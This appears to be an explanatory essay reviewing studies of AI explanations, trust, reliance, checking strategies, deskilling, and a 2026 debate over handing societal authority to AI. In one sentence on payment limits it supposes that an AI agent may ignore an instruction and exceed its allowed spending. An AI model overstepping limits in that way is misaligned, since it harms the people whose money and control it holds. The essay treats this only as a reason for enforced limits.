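*Is Trust Correlated with Explainability In AI?* (Atf and Lewis, 2025), a meta-analysis of 90 studies, found a correlation of about 0.2 between a system's explainability and people's trust in it (0.196 in the main table and 0.194 in the text). Squaring that suggests explainability accounts for about 4% of the variation in trust. The abstract calls the correlation moderate, but it is weak by the scale given in the body of the paper.

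Most of these studies measured trust with questionnaires, so they cannot show whether people relied on the right answers. A stronger correlation may not even be better. Atf and Lewis quote Cynthia Rudin and colleagues, who point out that being able to read a model may lead people to distrust it. If a bank's model rejected applicants for a silly reason, for example, a good explanation should reduce trust.

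Haag (2026), in *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance*, looked at accuracy instead, pooling 33 experiments in which people chose between fixed options, such as whether or not a comment was toxic. People who received AI advice with explanations did better than people working alone by 0.52 standard deviations, but better than people who received the same kind of advice without explanations by only 0.09 (95% confidence interval 0.01 to 0.16). Most of the improvement therefore came from the advice. In one recent experiment, the standard deviation of people's accuracy within a group was typically 11.5 percentage points. With that much variation, 0.09 standard deviations is about one percentage point.

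Even that estimate may be too high. In the experiments that Haag judged to have a high risk of bias, for example because they did not describe how they assigned people to groups, the benefit was 0.28. In those with a low risk, it was 0.05, which was not statistically significant. The type of explanation made no significant difference. Highlighting influential features, showing similar past cases and describing what would have changed the answer all had effects close to zero.

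Explanations usually seem to bring small benefits, at least for the kinds of explanation and task Haag included. An average close to zero could also result from large benefits in some tasks and harm in others, but Haag found that a few unusual results accounted for most of the variation between experiments, and that removing them left the average almost unchanged at 0.10. His analysis does not cover estimates on a continuous scale, or explanations given only after a task to help people learn.

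### Better decisions without better judgment

Explanations can improve people's decisions even if they don't help people recognise the AI's errors. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (Mishra, Holstein and colleagues, 2026) showed this in an experiment with 240 people in Germany and Austria. Participants saw photographs and specifications of 16 used cars and judged whether each was reasonably priced or overpriced. They received advice from OpenAI's GPT-5.1, and half of them saw a short written explanation with it. The researchers had selected the cars so that the advice was right 75% of the time.

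People with explanations followed right advice 74.6% of the time, compared with 69.9% for people without them. They overrode wrong advice 37.7% of the time, compared with 40.0%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. When there are only two possible answers, these rates determine the share of correct decisions:

$$\text{accuracy} = aF + (1-a)H$$

Here $a$ is the share of advice that is right, $F$ is how often people follow right advice, and $H$ is how often they override wrong advice. With $a = 0.75$, the gain from explanations was about $0.75 \times 4.7 - 0.25 \times 2.3 \approx 2.9$ percentage points.

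Mishra and colleagues call this gain an increase in appropriate reliance because they define the term as making the correct final decision. There is little sign of improvement by Schemmer's stricter standard. People agreed more often with a system that was usually right, but the researchers found no evidence that they got better at telling when it was wrong. The most accurate group was right 66.9% of the time, so it would have done better by following the AI on every car.

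The same experiment tested another form of transparency. Half the participants saw what the AI had concluded from the photographs alone and from the specifications alone, as well as its overall verdict. They followed correct advice more often than the other participants (74.7% against 69.8%) but overrode wrong advice less often (35.8% against 41.9%). Because the AI was right 75% of the time, this raised accuracy by about two percentage points, too small a gain for the experiment to confirm. If the AI had been right only half the time and people had reacted the same way, the extra information would have lowered their accuracy by about 0.6 points.

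Showing people the two assessments did harm only when the assessments agreed. For those cars, people overrode wrong advice 25.0% of the time when they saw the assessments, down from 37.5% when they didn't. When the assessments disagreed, seeing them made no difference to people's decisions. People seem to have taken agreement as a sign that the advice was right. But the researchers had chosen the cars so that the AI was right equally often whether or not the assessments agreed, and both assessments came from the same model, which could make the same mistake twice.

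### Something the user can check

An explanation is good evidence for an answer only if wrong answers tend to come with worse explanations. Language models are good at giving plausible reasons for wrong answers too. Suppose an AI is right 75% of the time, and its explanations sound plausible for 95% of its right answers and 90% of its wrong ones. The chance that an answer with a plausible explanation is right is

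$$\frac{0.75 \times 0.95}{0.75 \times 0.95 + 0.25 \times 0.90} \approx 0.76$$

so the explanation should hardly change anyone's mind. Now suppose the explanation also points to a document that the user can read, and that 95% of right answers but only 30% of wrong ones hold up when the user reads it. An answer that holds up is then right about 90% of the time. This works even if the explanation is not a faithful account of the model's computation, because the document supports or contradicts the answer however the model reached it.

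People who can't check an explanation often seem to treat it as a sign of competence. Mishra and colleagues cite an experiment by Eiband and colleagues in which even explanations with no useful content could increase trust. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers and colleagues, 2025) later found that longer explanations made people more confident in a model's answers even when the extra length did not make the answers more accurate. Steyvers's team reduced this problem by matching the wording of the explanations to the model's internal confidence, which gave people a reason to treat answers that were likely to be right differently from those that were likely to be wrong.

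In *Unveiling the hidden layer*, Matschak, Nastjuk and colleagues (2026) examined the role of perceived competence. They asked 200 people whether each of 12 cars was worth more than $15,000, then let them revise their answers after seeing advice that was deliberately wrong half the time. About half the participants also saw which features of the car had influenced the advice. On average, participants changed 0.6 answers from wrong to right and 1.0 from right to wrong, so the advice made their answers less accurate overall.

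Participants who found the AI more transparent also tended to consider it more competent. Those who considered it more competent switched to wrong answers more often, but did not switch to right answers significantly more often. Participants who held the AI responsible for the outcome showed the same pattern. This fits the idea that explanations can persuade without informing, but it is weak evidence that the explanations caused the bad decisions. The researchers randomised only who saw explanations, and trusting people might rate an AI as both transparent and competent whatever it showed them. The correlation between seeing explanations and switching to wrong answers was only 0.105, which could be due to chance in a sample of 200.

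*Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim et al., 2025) provides the clearest comparison of persuasive and checkable content. The study gave 308 people a language model's answers to factual questions and varied whether explanations or sources came with them. Explanations made people rely more on both right and wrong answers. People relied less on wrong answers when the response included sources or when its explanation was inconsistent. Blanchard and colleagues suggest that sources make checking easier, while an explanation can make people feel that there is nothing left to check.

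Sources may also have helped for another reason. *Show me the evidence* (Warren, Shklovski and colleagues, 2026) reports that Kim's participants opened at least one source only 22 to 28% of the time, so the mere presence of respectable links may have affected some people. Kim's team had chosen sources that contained correct information, but a real chatbot may cite a page that is wrong or doesn't support the answer. Its users would then get less protection.

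Warren and colleagues asked 208 people to evaluate an AI fact-checker's verdicts on eight claims, half of which the AI had judged wrongly. They made checking much easier by providing two documents on the same screen, and 64% of participants opened both for every claim. Some participants also saw an explanation of the verdict, others saw an explanation of why the AI was more or less certain, and a control group saw only the verdict and a percentage for its certainty. For each claim, participants could use the AI's verdict or say that it needed more research.

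The table compares these results with those of the used-car experiment.

| Task and explanation | Followed right advice | Followed wrong advice | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Used cars, none | 69.9% | 60.0% | 9.9 points |
| Used cars, written reasons | 74.6% | 62.3% | 12.3 points |
| Fact-checking, none | 72.8% | 35.5% | 37.3 points |
| Fact-checking, reasons for the verdict | 76.1% | 39.5% | 36.6 points |
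| Fact-checking, reasons for the certainty | 71.4% | 32.1% | 39.3 points |

The last column shows how well people told right advice from wrong. Explanations made no significant difference to this score in either experiment, but the fact-checkers' score was about three times as high as the score in the car experiment. The documents are a likely reason, since fact-checkers could use them to see that a verdict was wrong, while the explanations in the car experiment gave people no new evidence about the car. But the tasks and choices also differed in other ways. Warren and colleagues gave every participant access to the documents, so their experiment can't show how much the documents helped.

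Explanations changed how people checked. Participants in the control group opened all the documents 83% of the time, compared with 55 to 57% in the groups with explanations. Some people evidently used the explanation as a summary and read less. Mistakes didn't noticeably increase, and some participants said that a mismatch between the explanation and the documents had helped them spot errors. Reading less would be riskier with a system whose summaries were less accurate.

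People's ability to check also depends on what they know. In the used-car experiment, participants who knew more about cars were more likely to override wrong advice. Of the 22 experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, 20 used laypeople, and many of the tasks had little to do with the participants' expertise. A radiologist may recognize that a program has highlighted a harmless shadow on an X-ray, while a layperson would see only the highlight.

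### Warnings, test results and certificates

Developers can also tell people about a system's reliability without explaining individual answers, most simply with a general warning that it makes mistakes. Blanchard and colleagues report that, in a study by Kıyak and colleagues, the warning "ChatGPT can make mistakes" did not change how medical students used its diagnostic advice. In a study by Spearing and colleagues, an intervention that focused on the source of information made people more sceptical of AI in general but did not reduce the influence of specific pieces of AI-generated misinformation. A warning beside every answer gives people no reason to doubt one answer more than another.

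Bo and colleagues (2025) tested stronger measures in *To Rely or Not to Rely?* They gave 400 people a language model's advice on law-school admission questions and on estimating quantities in pictures. Some of the advice came with a disclaimer, some had its uncertain parts highlighted, and some only implied an answer. These measures reduced overreliance but generally failed to improve appropriate reliance, which suggests people also rejected more of the good advice. In some cases, people became more confident after wrongly following or rejecting the advice.

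More specific information seems to work better. In experiments reviewed by Blanchard and colleagues, Cabrera and colleagues gave people descriptions of the situations in which an AI tended to fail. The descriptions helped people find errors and rely on the AI more appropriately in three kinds of task. Audits could supply this sort of information. If an audit found that a medical chatbot often got children's doses wrong, a parent would know which answers to check with a pharmacist.

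Overall test results can also affect trust. In *Understanding the Effect of Accuracy on Trust in Machine Learning Models*, Yin, Wortman Vaughan and Wallach (2019) told people how accurate a model had been on test data and then let them use it. People's trust depended on both the stated accuracy and the accuracy they observed, whether the researchers measured trust by ratings or by how often people changed their predictions to match the model's. An accurate published test result can therefore move people's reliance in the right direction, but people can't use it to identify which individual answers to reject.

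A certification label reduces an auditor's findings to a single mark. Scharowski and colleagues (2023), in *Certification Labels for Trustworthy AI*, interviewed 12 people and surveyed another 302 about AI systems with and without such a label. The label increased people's trust and their willingness to use the systems, especially when the stakes were high. But the survey described hypothetical uses of AI and did not vary the systems' quality, so it does not show whether labels lead people to trust good systems more than bad ones.

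People may also respond more to who built a system than to explanations of how it works. Atf and Lewis describe a study by Cech and Wagner in which Vienna residents used a tool that estimated their carbon footprints. Detailed explanations of the calculations made little difference to them. They trusted the tool largely because they believed it was built by researchers rather than a company seeking profit. That is a reasonable basis for trust if researchers have less reason to mislead people, but it isn't evidence that the calculations are right.

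Certificates in other fields show that a certificate's value depends on who issues it. In *Adverse Selection in Online "Trust" Certifications* (2011), the economist Benjamin Edelman compared websites with and without a privacy seal from the company TRUSTe. The certified sites were more than twice as likely to be untrustworthy, so visitors who relied on the seal would have done better to ignore it. TRUSTe's standards were lax, and a dubious site had more to gain from a seal than a site people already trusted did. In 2014 the US Federal Trade Commission charged that TRUSTe had failed to carry out more than 1,000 of the annual reviews it had promised.

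Restaurant hygiene grades in Los Angeles worked better. In 1998 the county began requiring restaurants to display their latest inspection grade in the window. *The Effect of Information on Product Quality* (Jin and Leslie, 2003) found that customers' choices became sensitive to differences in hygiene and that inspection scores rose. Customers didn't need to understand food safety, because the grade depended on an inspection and could fall after a bad one. A safety label for AI could work similarly if an auditor lowered it whenever an update made the system worse, and if users saw the new grade before they next relied on the system.

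## How should people rely on a system that outperforms them?

People may choose to use an AI system because of a certificate or a list of sources, but they still have to decide what to do when they disagree with one of its answers. If the system is usually better than they are, overriding it will usually make things worse. The system will still sometimes be wrong, and those are the cases that a less able person is least likely to recognise.

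Suppose an AI answers 95% of yes-or-no questions correctly, a person answers 80% correctly, and their mistakes are independent. On average, they will disagree on 23 of every 100 questions, with the AI right on 19 of those and the person right on four. A person who overrode the AI at every disagreement would reduce accuracy from 95% to 80%. Overriding it only when it was wrong would raise accuracy to 99%, but the person feels equally confident in the 19 cases where the AI is right.

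### When people and AI do better together

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments that measured people alone, an AI alone and the two together. On average, the combinations did better than people alone by 0.64 standard deviations, but worse than the better of the two by 0.23. The combination beat people alone by 0.46 when people were better than the AI, but did worse than the AI alone by 0.54 when the AI was better.

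One research team in the analysis used the same experimental design for several tasks. The AI was 73% accurate at spotting fake hotel reviews, people were 55% accurate, and together they were 69% accurate. With photographs of birds, the AI was 73% accurate, people were 81% accurate, and together they were 90% accurate. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust themselves. They did not test this explanation, but if it is right, people will be worst at judging when to override the systems that outperform them most.

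In October 2026, the same three researchers, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, published an update in *AutoAnalysis* that covered 420 newer papers on generative AI and found a similar pattern. Combinations of people and AI outperformed people alone by 0.53 standard deviations. In the 171 comparisons that also measured the AI alone, the combinations did worse than the better of the person or the AI by 0.35 standard deviations. AI agents found the papers and extracted the numbers, and the researchers checked only 30 papers at each stage, so some of the data may be wrong. The agreement with the earlier analysis is still reassuring, because the two analyses cover almost entirely different studies.

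In more than 95% of the systems in the 2024 analysis, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output. This may be a poor arrangement, because combinations in the 2026 analysis did better when people and AI handled different parts of the task. However, that finding compares different experiments and may reflect other differences between them.

People can also contribute by forming their own opinions separately. The Max Planck Society's *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses* describes an analysis of more than 40,000 diagnoses of about 2,100 written cases. Groups that combined human and AI diagnoses were more accurate than doctors or AI systems alone, because the two made different kinds of mistakes.

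### Deferring to a better judge

Philosophers debated how far to defer to human experts long before AI systems began to outperform them. Defenders of preemptionism, including Linda Zagzebski, hold that people should replace their own reasons with the expert's verdict. They argue that if an authority has a reliably better track record than you, mixing in your own reasons will only make you less accurate.

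Lange (2025), in *Epistemic Deference to AI*, argues that it is too risky for people to replace their own reasoning with an AI's verdict. An authority can overlook something that a layperson knows, and an AI's success may lead users to assume that it has considered everything. An AI may also give none of the hints of doubt that human experts sometimes give. A doctor who drops her own reasoning for an unexplained verdict also has no grounds for the diagnosis.

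Lange prefers a "total evidence" view, in which the AI's output is a strong reason that people add to their own. People should defer by default to a system with demonstrated superiority, but withhold or reconsider deference if

- the question is outside the domain in which the system has been validated
- there is evidence of systematic bias or recurring errors
- a comparably reliable person or AI disagrees
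- they have independent reasons that the system plausibly did not consider

In practice this is close to preemptionism with exceptions. The exceptions are hard to apply to the most capable systems because there may be no comparably reliable person, and another AI that learned from similar data may share their errors. The last condition is the most useful but also the easiest to abuse. A doctor who knows that a patient secretly stopped taking a drug has information that the AI lacks, but a doctor with a strong hunch may have no such information and can easily think otherwise. Lange accepts that few current systems have earned this default deference.

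The two views differ most in how confident people should be. In the yes-or-no example, the AI's answer is 99% likely to be right when the person independently agrees with it, and 83% likely when the person disagrees. The person should go with the AI's answer either way, but someone who discards their own opinion will be 95% confident in both cases and miss a useful warning. The disagreements make up 23% of the questions but contain 80% of the AI's errors, so a person who can't safely override the AI can still help decide which answers need checking. The benefit shrinks if the person and the AI tend to make the same mistakes.

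### Handlers instead of users

In *AI, Trust, and Teaming*, Wood (2026) proposes that soldiers and other professionals treat opaque AI systems as a handler treats a working dog. The handler can't explain how the dog's brain works but knows what is likely to make that particular dog misbehave. Wood thinks this familiarity matters more for trust than transparency does.

Under this proposal, handlers would be present while developers train the system. The handlers would see its mistakes, learn how the developers correct them, and try to trick or break the system. They would also take part in repairs after a mission. A handler would be responsible for deciding to let the system act, just as a dog handler is responsible for taking off the muzzle.

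Wood acknowledges that the comparison with dogs has limits. One AI can control many weapons at once, so a single fault can spread in a way that one dog's mistake cannot. AI systems also fail for different reasons, such as corrupted training data. And soldiers can become too attached to machines. One ran 164 feet under machine-gun fire to recover a robot.

Trying to break a system before relying on it is good advice for professionals in any field. But Wood only sketches the proposal, without testing it, and familiarity with a system, like any small sample, reveals little about rare faults or the next version of the model. Most importantly, a dog handler can usually see when the dog has done something wrong. Officials who can't tell whether an AI's energy plan is good don't get that feedback, so they have little chance to develop a feel for its mistakes.

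### When to check an answer

Checking everything would cancel much of the benefit of using a better system. The rule from the maze experiments also shows when to skip a check. If a check would catch every error, it makes sense to accept an answer unchecked when its chance of being wrong, $p$, times the loss from a mistake, $L$, is less than the cost of checking, $c$:

$$pL < c$$

If a mistake would cost $5,000 and a check costs $20, the error rate has to be below 0.4%.

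Most checks catch only a share $d$ of errors, so the condition becomes $p < c/(dL)$. A $20 check that catches half the errors is worth paying for only if the error rate is above 0.8%. *Verification Allocation in Stylized LLM Agent Pipelines under Hidden Tool Degradation* (2026) extends this reasoning to the choice between weaker and stronger checks. Suppose an expert charges $100 and catches 90% of errors. The extra $80 catches another 40% of errors, so the expert is worth choosing over the cheaper check only if the error rate is above 4%.

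People can also reject an answer without checking it thoroughly. In *When to Trust the Cheap Check* (2026), a cheap test estimates the chance that an answer is right, and a person then accepts it, rejects it or pays for a thorough check. If wrongly rejecting a good answer costs $200 and the other figures stay the same, the best policy is to accept answers that are more than 99.6% likely to be right, reject those below 10%, and thoroughly check the rest.

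These calculations need a known error rate and a limit on the loss. By the rule of three, showing that the error rate is below 0.4% takes about 750 trials without an error, on similar questions whose answers someone can check. If a mistake could cost $5 million, the threshold falls from 0.4% to four in a million, and the number of trials rises to 750,000. For an agent that controls a company's computers for a month, nobody may be able to say how large the loss could be.

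Checking also has to catch errors, and a person checking a far more capable system may catch almost none. As $d$ approaches zero, the threshold $c/(dL)$ grows without limit, so a person following the rule would accept every answer unchecked. A useless check is a waste of money, but skipping it doesn't make the answer safe to act on. The person then has to choose between acting on the unchecked answer and doing without it.

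*When Is a Memory Safe Enough to Act On?* (2026) analyses when AI agents should act on stored information that might be wrong. Suppose the information has a 5% chance of being wrong and a check is correct 90% of the time. Information that passes the check is wrong about 0.6% of the time, and information that fails is wrong about 32% of the time. If not acting would cost $1,000, the check can be useful only when a mistake would cost between about $3,100 and $172,000. Below that range the agent should act even if the information fails the check, and above it the agent should not act even if the information passes. Many of the decisions for which people would most like superhuman advice, such as national energy policy, have very high stakes and weak checks, so even advice that passes may well be too risky to act on.

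### Aids that do not require understanding the mechanism

If a system stated how likely each answer was to be right, people could apply the checking rule to individual answers. The stated confidence would have to be well calibrated, meaning that about 90% of the answers given with 90% confidence are right. Even a perfectly calibrated system may not help people find the wrong answers, because it could be right 90% of the time and report 90% confidence in every answer. In their 2024 analysis, Vaccaro and colleagues found that showing people the AI's confidence made no significant difference to how well people and AI performed together. People may do better with a fixed rule, such as sending every answer below 99.6% confidence to an expert, than by weighing the number themselves. But the rule's reliability depends on the calibration, which developers can measure only on questions with known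 answers.

People can estimate a system's error rate by checking random answers, even if the system doesn't report how confident it is. If 1% of its answers are wrong, checking 300 at random gives about a 95% chance of finding at least one error, whether the system has produced ten thousand answers or ten million. *Human-AI-Powered Hypothesis Testing* (2026) develops a more selective method, in which people use cheap AI judgments first and pay for a human one only when the information is worth the cost. Checking the most doubtful answers should find more errors for the same money, but it would miss errors that look like sound answers, so it makes sense to reserve some checks for answers that nobody doubts. Spot checks are poor protection against a single disastrous mistake, because they will probably miss it.

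It also helps to have people commit to an answer before they see the AI's. Their disagreement is then informative, and in earlier experiments people who did this accepted fewer of the AI's wrong suggestions. But people tend to stick to their first answer, which leads to more mistakes when the AI is usually better. They can avoid these mistakes by treating a disagreement as a reason to check rather than override the AI's answer.

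Answering first may also help people stay in practice. In a logic-puzzle experiment in *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), people who had asked a simulated AI for help did worse once the AI was removed. Their performance seemed to depend more on how much they had kept reasoning on their own than on how often they had asked for help. The experiment didn't directly test answering first, and the people who asked for help may have been weaker at the puzzles to begin with.

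Limits on what a system may do alone reduce the possible loss. A company might let an agent make payments of up to $500 and require a person's approval above that. It also has to cap the total, or a faulty agent could make a thousand small payments. Software has to enforce both limits, since an agent may ignore an instruction.

Reversibility reduces the loss in a different way. Suppose a bank holds payments for a day, and cancelling a mistaken $5,000 payment costs $50. If someone always noticed the mistake in time, the error rate at which a $20 check becomes worthwhile would rise from 0.4% to 40%. If someone noticed only 90% of mistakes in time, the average loss would be

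$$0.9 \times 50 + 0.1 \times 5000 = \$545$$

and the threshold would be about 3.7%. A delay is therefore much less useful when nobody is able to recognise the mistake. Some errors, such as a published secret, can't be reversed at all.

### What long reliance does to skill

All these aids assume that people remain able to check the system's work, but using the system may erode that ability. *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983), a paper about industrial control systems, describes the problem. Designers automate the work they can and leave the rest to a human operator, who must monitor the machine and take over when it fails. The operator gets little practice at the task but has to perform it under the most difficult conditions. Bainbridge observed that the more advanced the system is, "the more crucial may be the contribution of the human operator". Operators of reliable machines may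 therefore need more training than people who do the work by hand.

The best-known evidence from modern AI concerns colonoscopy, in which doctors search the bowel for adenomas, growths that can become cancerous. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes a 2025 study by Budzyń and colleagues of 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres. In the three months before the centres introduced an AI that highlights possible growths, the doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of procedures. In the three months afterwards, they found at least one in 22.4% of the procedures they did without the AI.

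The doctors may have lost skill, but the study compared two periods without assigning patients at random. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) summarises the published objections. Patients in the two periods differed in ways that affect detection, the researchers did not report how long the doctors spent looking, and the average number of adenomas per procedure did not fall significantly. The ASCO Post's *Routine AI Assistance May Lead to Loss of Skills in Endoscopists* reports that the detection rate with the AI was 25.3%, also below the original 28.4%. A change in the patients could explain both declines.

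Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) found no such loss of skill in a Norwegian trial, reported in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*. They followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after the doctors used an AI. The six experienced doctors found a growth of at least 5 millimetres in 28.3% of procedures before using the AI and 27.2% after it was removed. The seven less experienced doctors improved from 31.9% to 39.5% with the AI, but after its removal they were not significantly better or worse than at the start. The trial doesn't rule out a moderate loss, since the 95% confidence interval for the experienced doctors includes a fall to about 23%. Most doctors also used the AI for only about 100 procedures, so the trial provides little evidence about the effects of relying on it for years.

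Beginners may never acquire the skill. *Brainrot* (2026) describes a study by Shen and Tamkin of 52 novice programmers. Those with AI help understood the concepts less well and were worse at reading and debugging code, especially if they used the AI passively. They were also not significantly more efficient. How people use AI may be easier to change than whether they use it. *Designing Against Deskilling* (2026) reports that feedback on users' own thinking led them to hand less of it over to an AI assistant.

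People can lose some skills without serious harm, such as navigating by the stars, which most never need to do. The loss matters more when people need the skill to notice the system's errors or to carry on when the system fails. In the checking rule, a loss of skill lowers $d$, the share of errors that a check catches. A hospital could help doctors keep their skills by having them do some procedures without AI, though patients might reasonably object if the AI finds more cancers.

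### Relying on answers and handing over authority

In November 2026, AI executives argued publicly about whether people should ever give decision-making power to superintelligent AI. Mills (2026) reported in *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency* that some Anthropic employees think humanity will, and in many cases should, hand over authority once it is safe. Supporters compare this to self-driving cars, arguing that people should drive much less if statistics show that the cars are safer than human drivers. Alexandr Wang, who leads AI at Meta, wrote that people should not accept a "handover" of society to AI, and OpenAI's Sam Altman said he wanted people to have agency over the future.

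Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called it absurd to suggest that he wanted people to surrender their free will. He said Axios's reporting had confused letting AI govern society with letting it complete a task from beginning to end (Castro, 2026, *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI*). He also said that no gain in efficiency or security would justify giving up legitimacy or self-determination (Mills, 2026, *Anthropic CEO pushes back on Axios reporting on AI and free will*). He considered automation clearly desirable in many cases of driving, drug design and programming, and he accused rival executives of repeating slogans about human control without changing their products. Axios stood by its report.

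In *Dario Amodei disavowed AI handoverism. I don't believe him*, Williams (2026) rejects his answer and argues that it is reasonable to infer support for a handover from Amodei's writing, and that other Anthropic leaders have been more explicit. Mills had cited a 2024 essay in which Amodei described a possible economy where AI systems distribute resources, perhaps according to values derived from humans. Describing such an economy as possible is weaker than recommending it, and Anthropic says it trains its Claude models not to undermine human oversight.

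Amodei's distinction matters whatever his own views are. Crash statistics can justify relying on a car because people agree that crashes are bad and can count them. No similar statistic could show that an AI distributes wealth correctly, because people disagree about which distribution is correct. Even an AI that never made a factual mistake would have to favour some people's aims over others'. Authority also binds people who disagree with a decision. Someone who relies on an AI's answer can stop, but a government that had transferred its authority to an AI might be unable to take it back.

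A society could also lose control without formally giving it up. OpenAI's Dean Ball told a Harvard audience in October that many people in the industry expect AI to take increasing control because they think this is inevitable rather than good, according to The Harvard Crimson's *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects “Silent Consensus” That AI Will Sideline Humans* (2026). An official who approves every AI recommendation can still legally refuse one, but if nobody in the department can judge the recommendations or do the work without the AI, the official will rarely have a good reason to refuse or a workable alternative.
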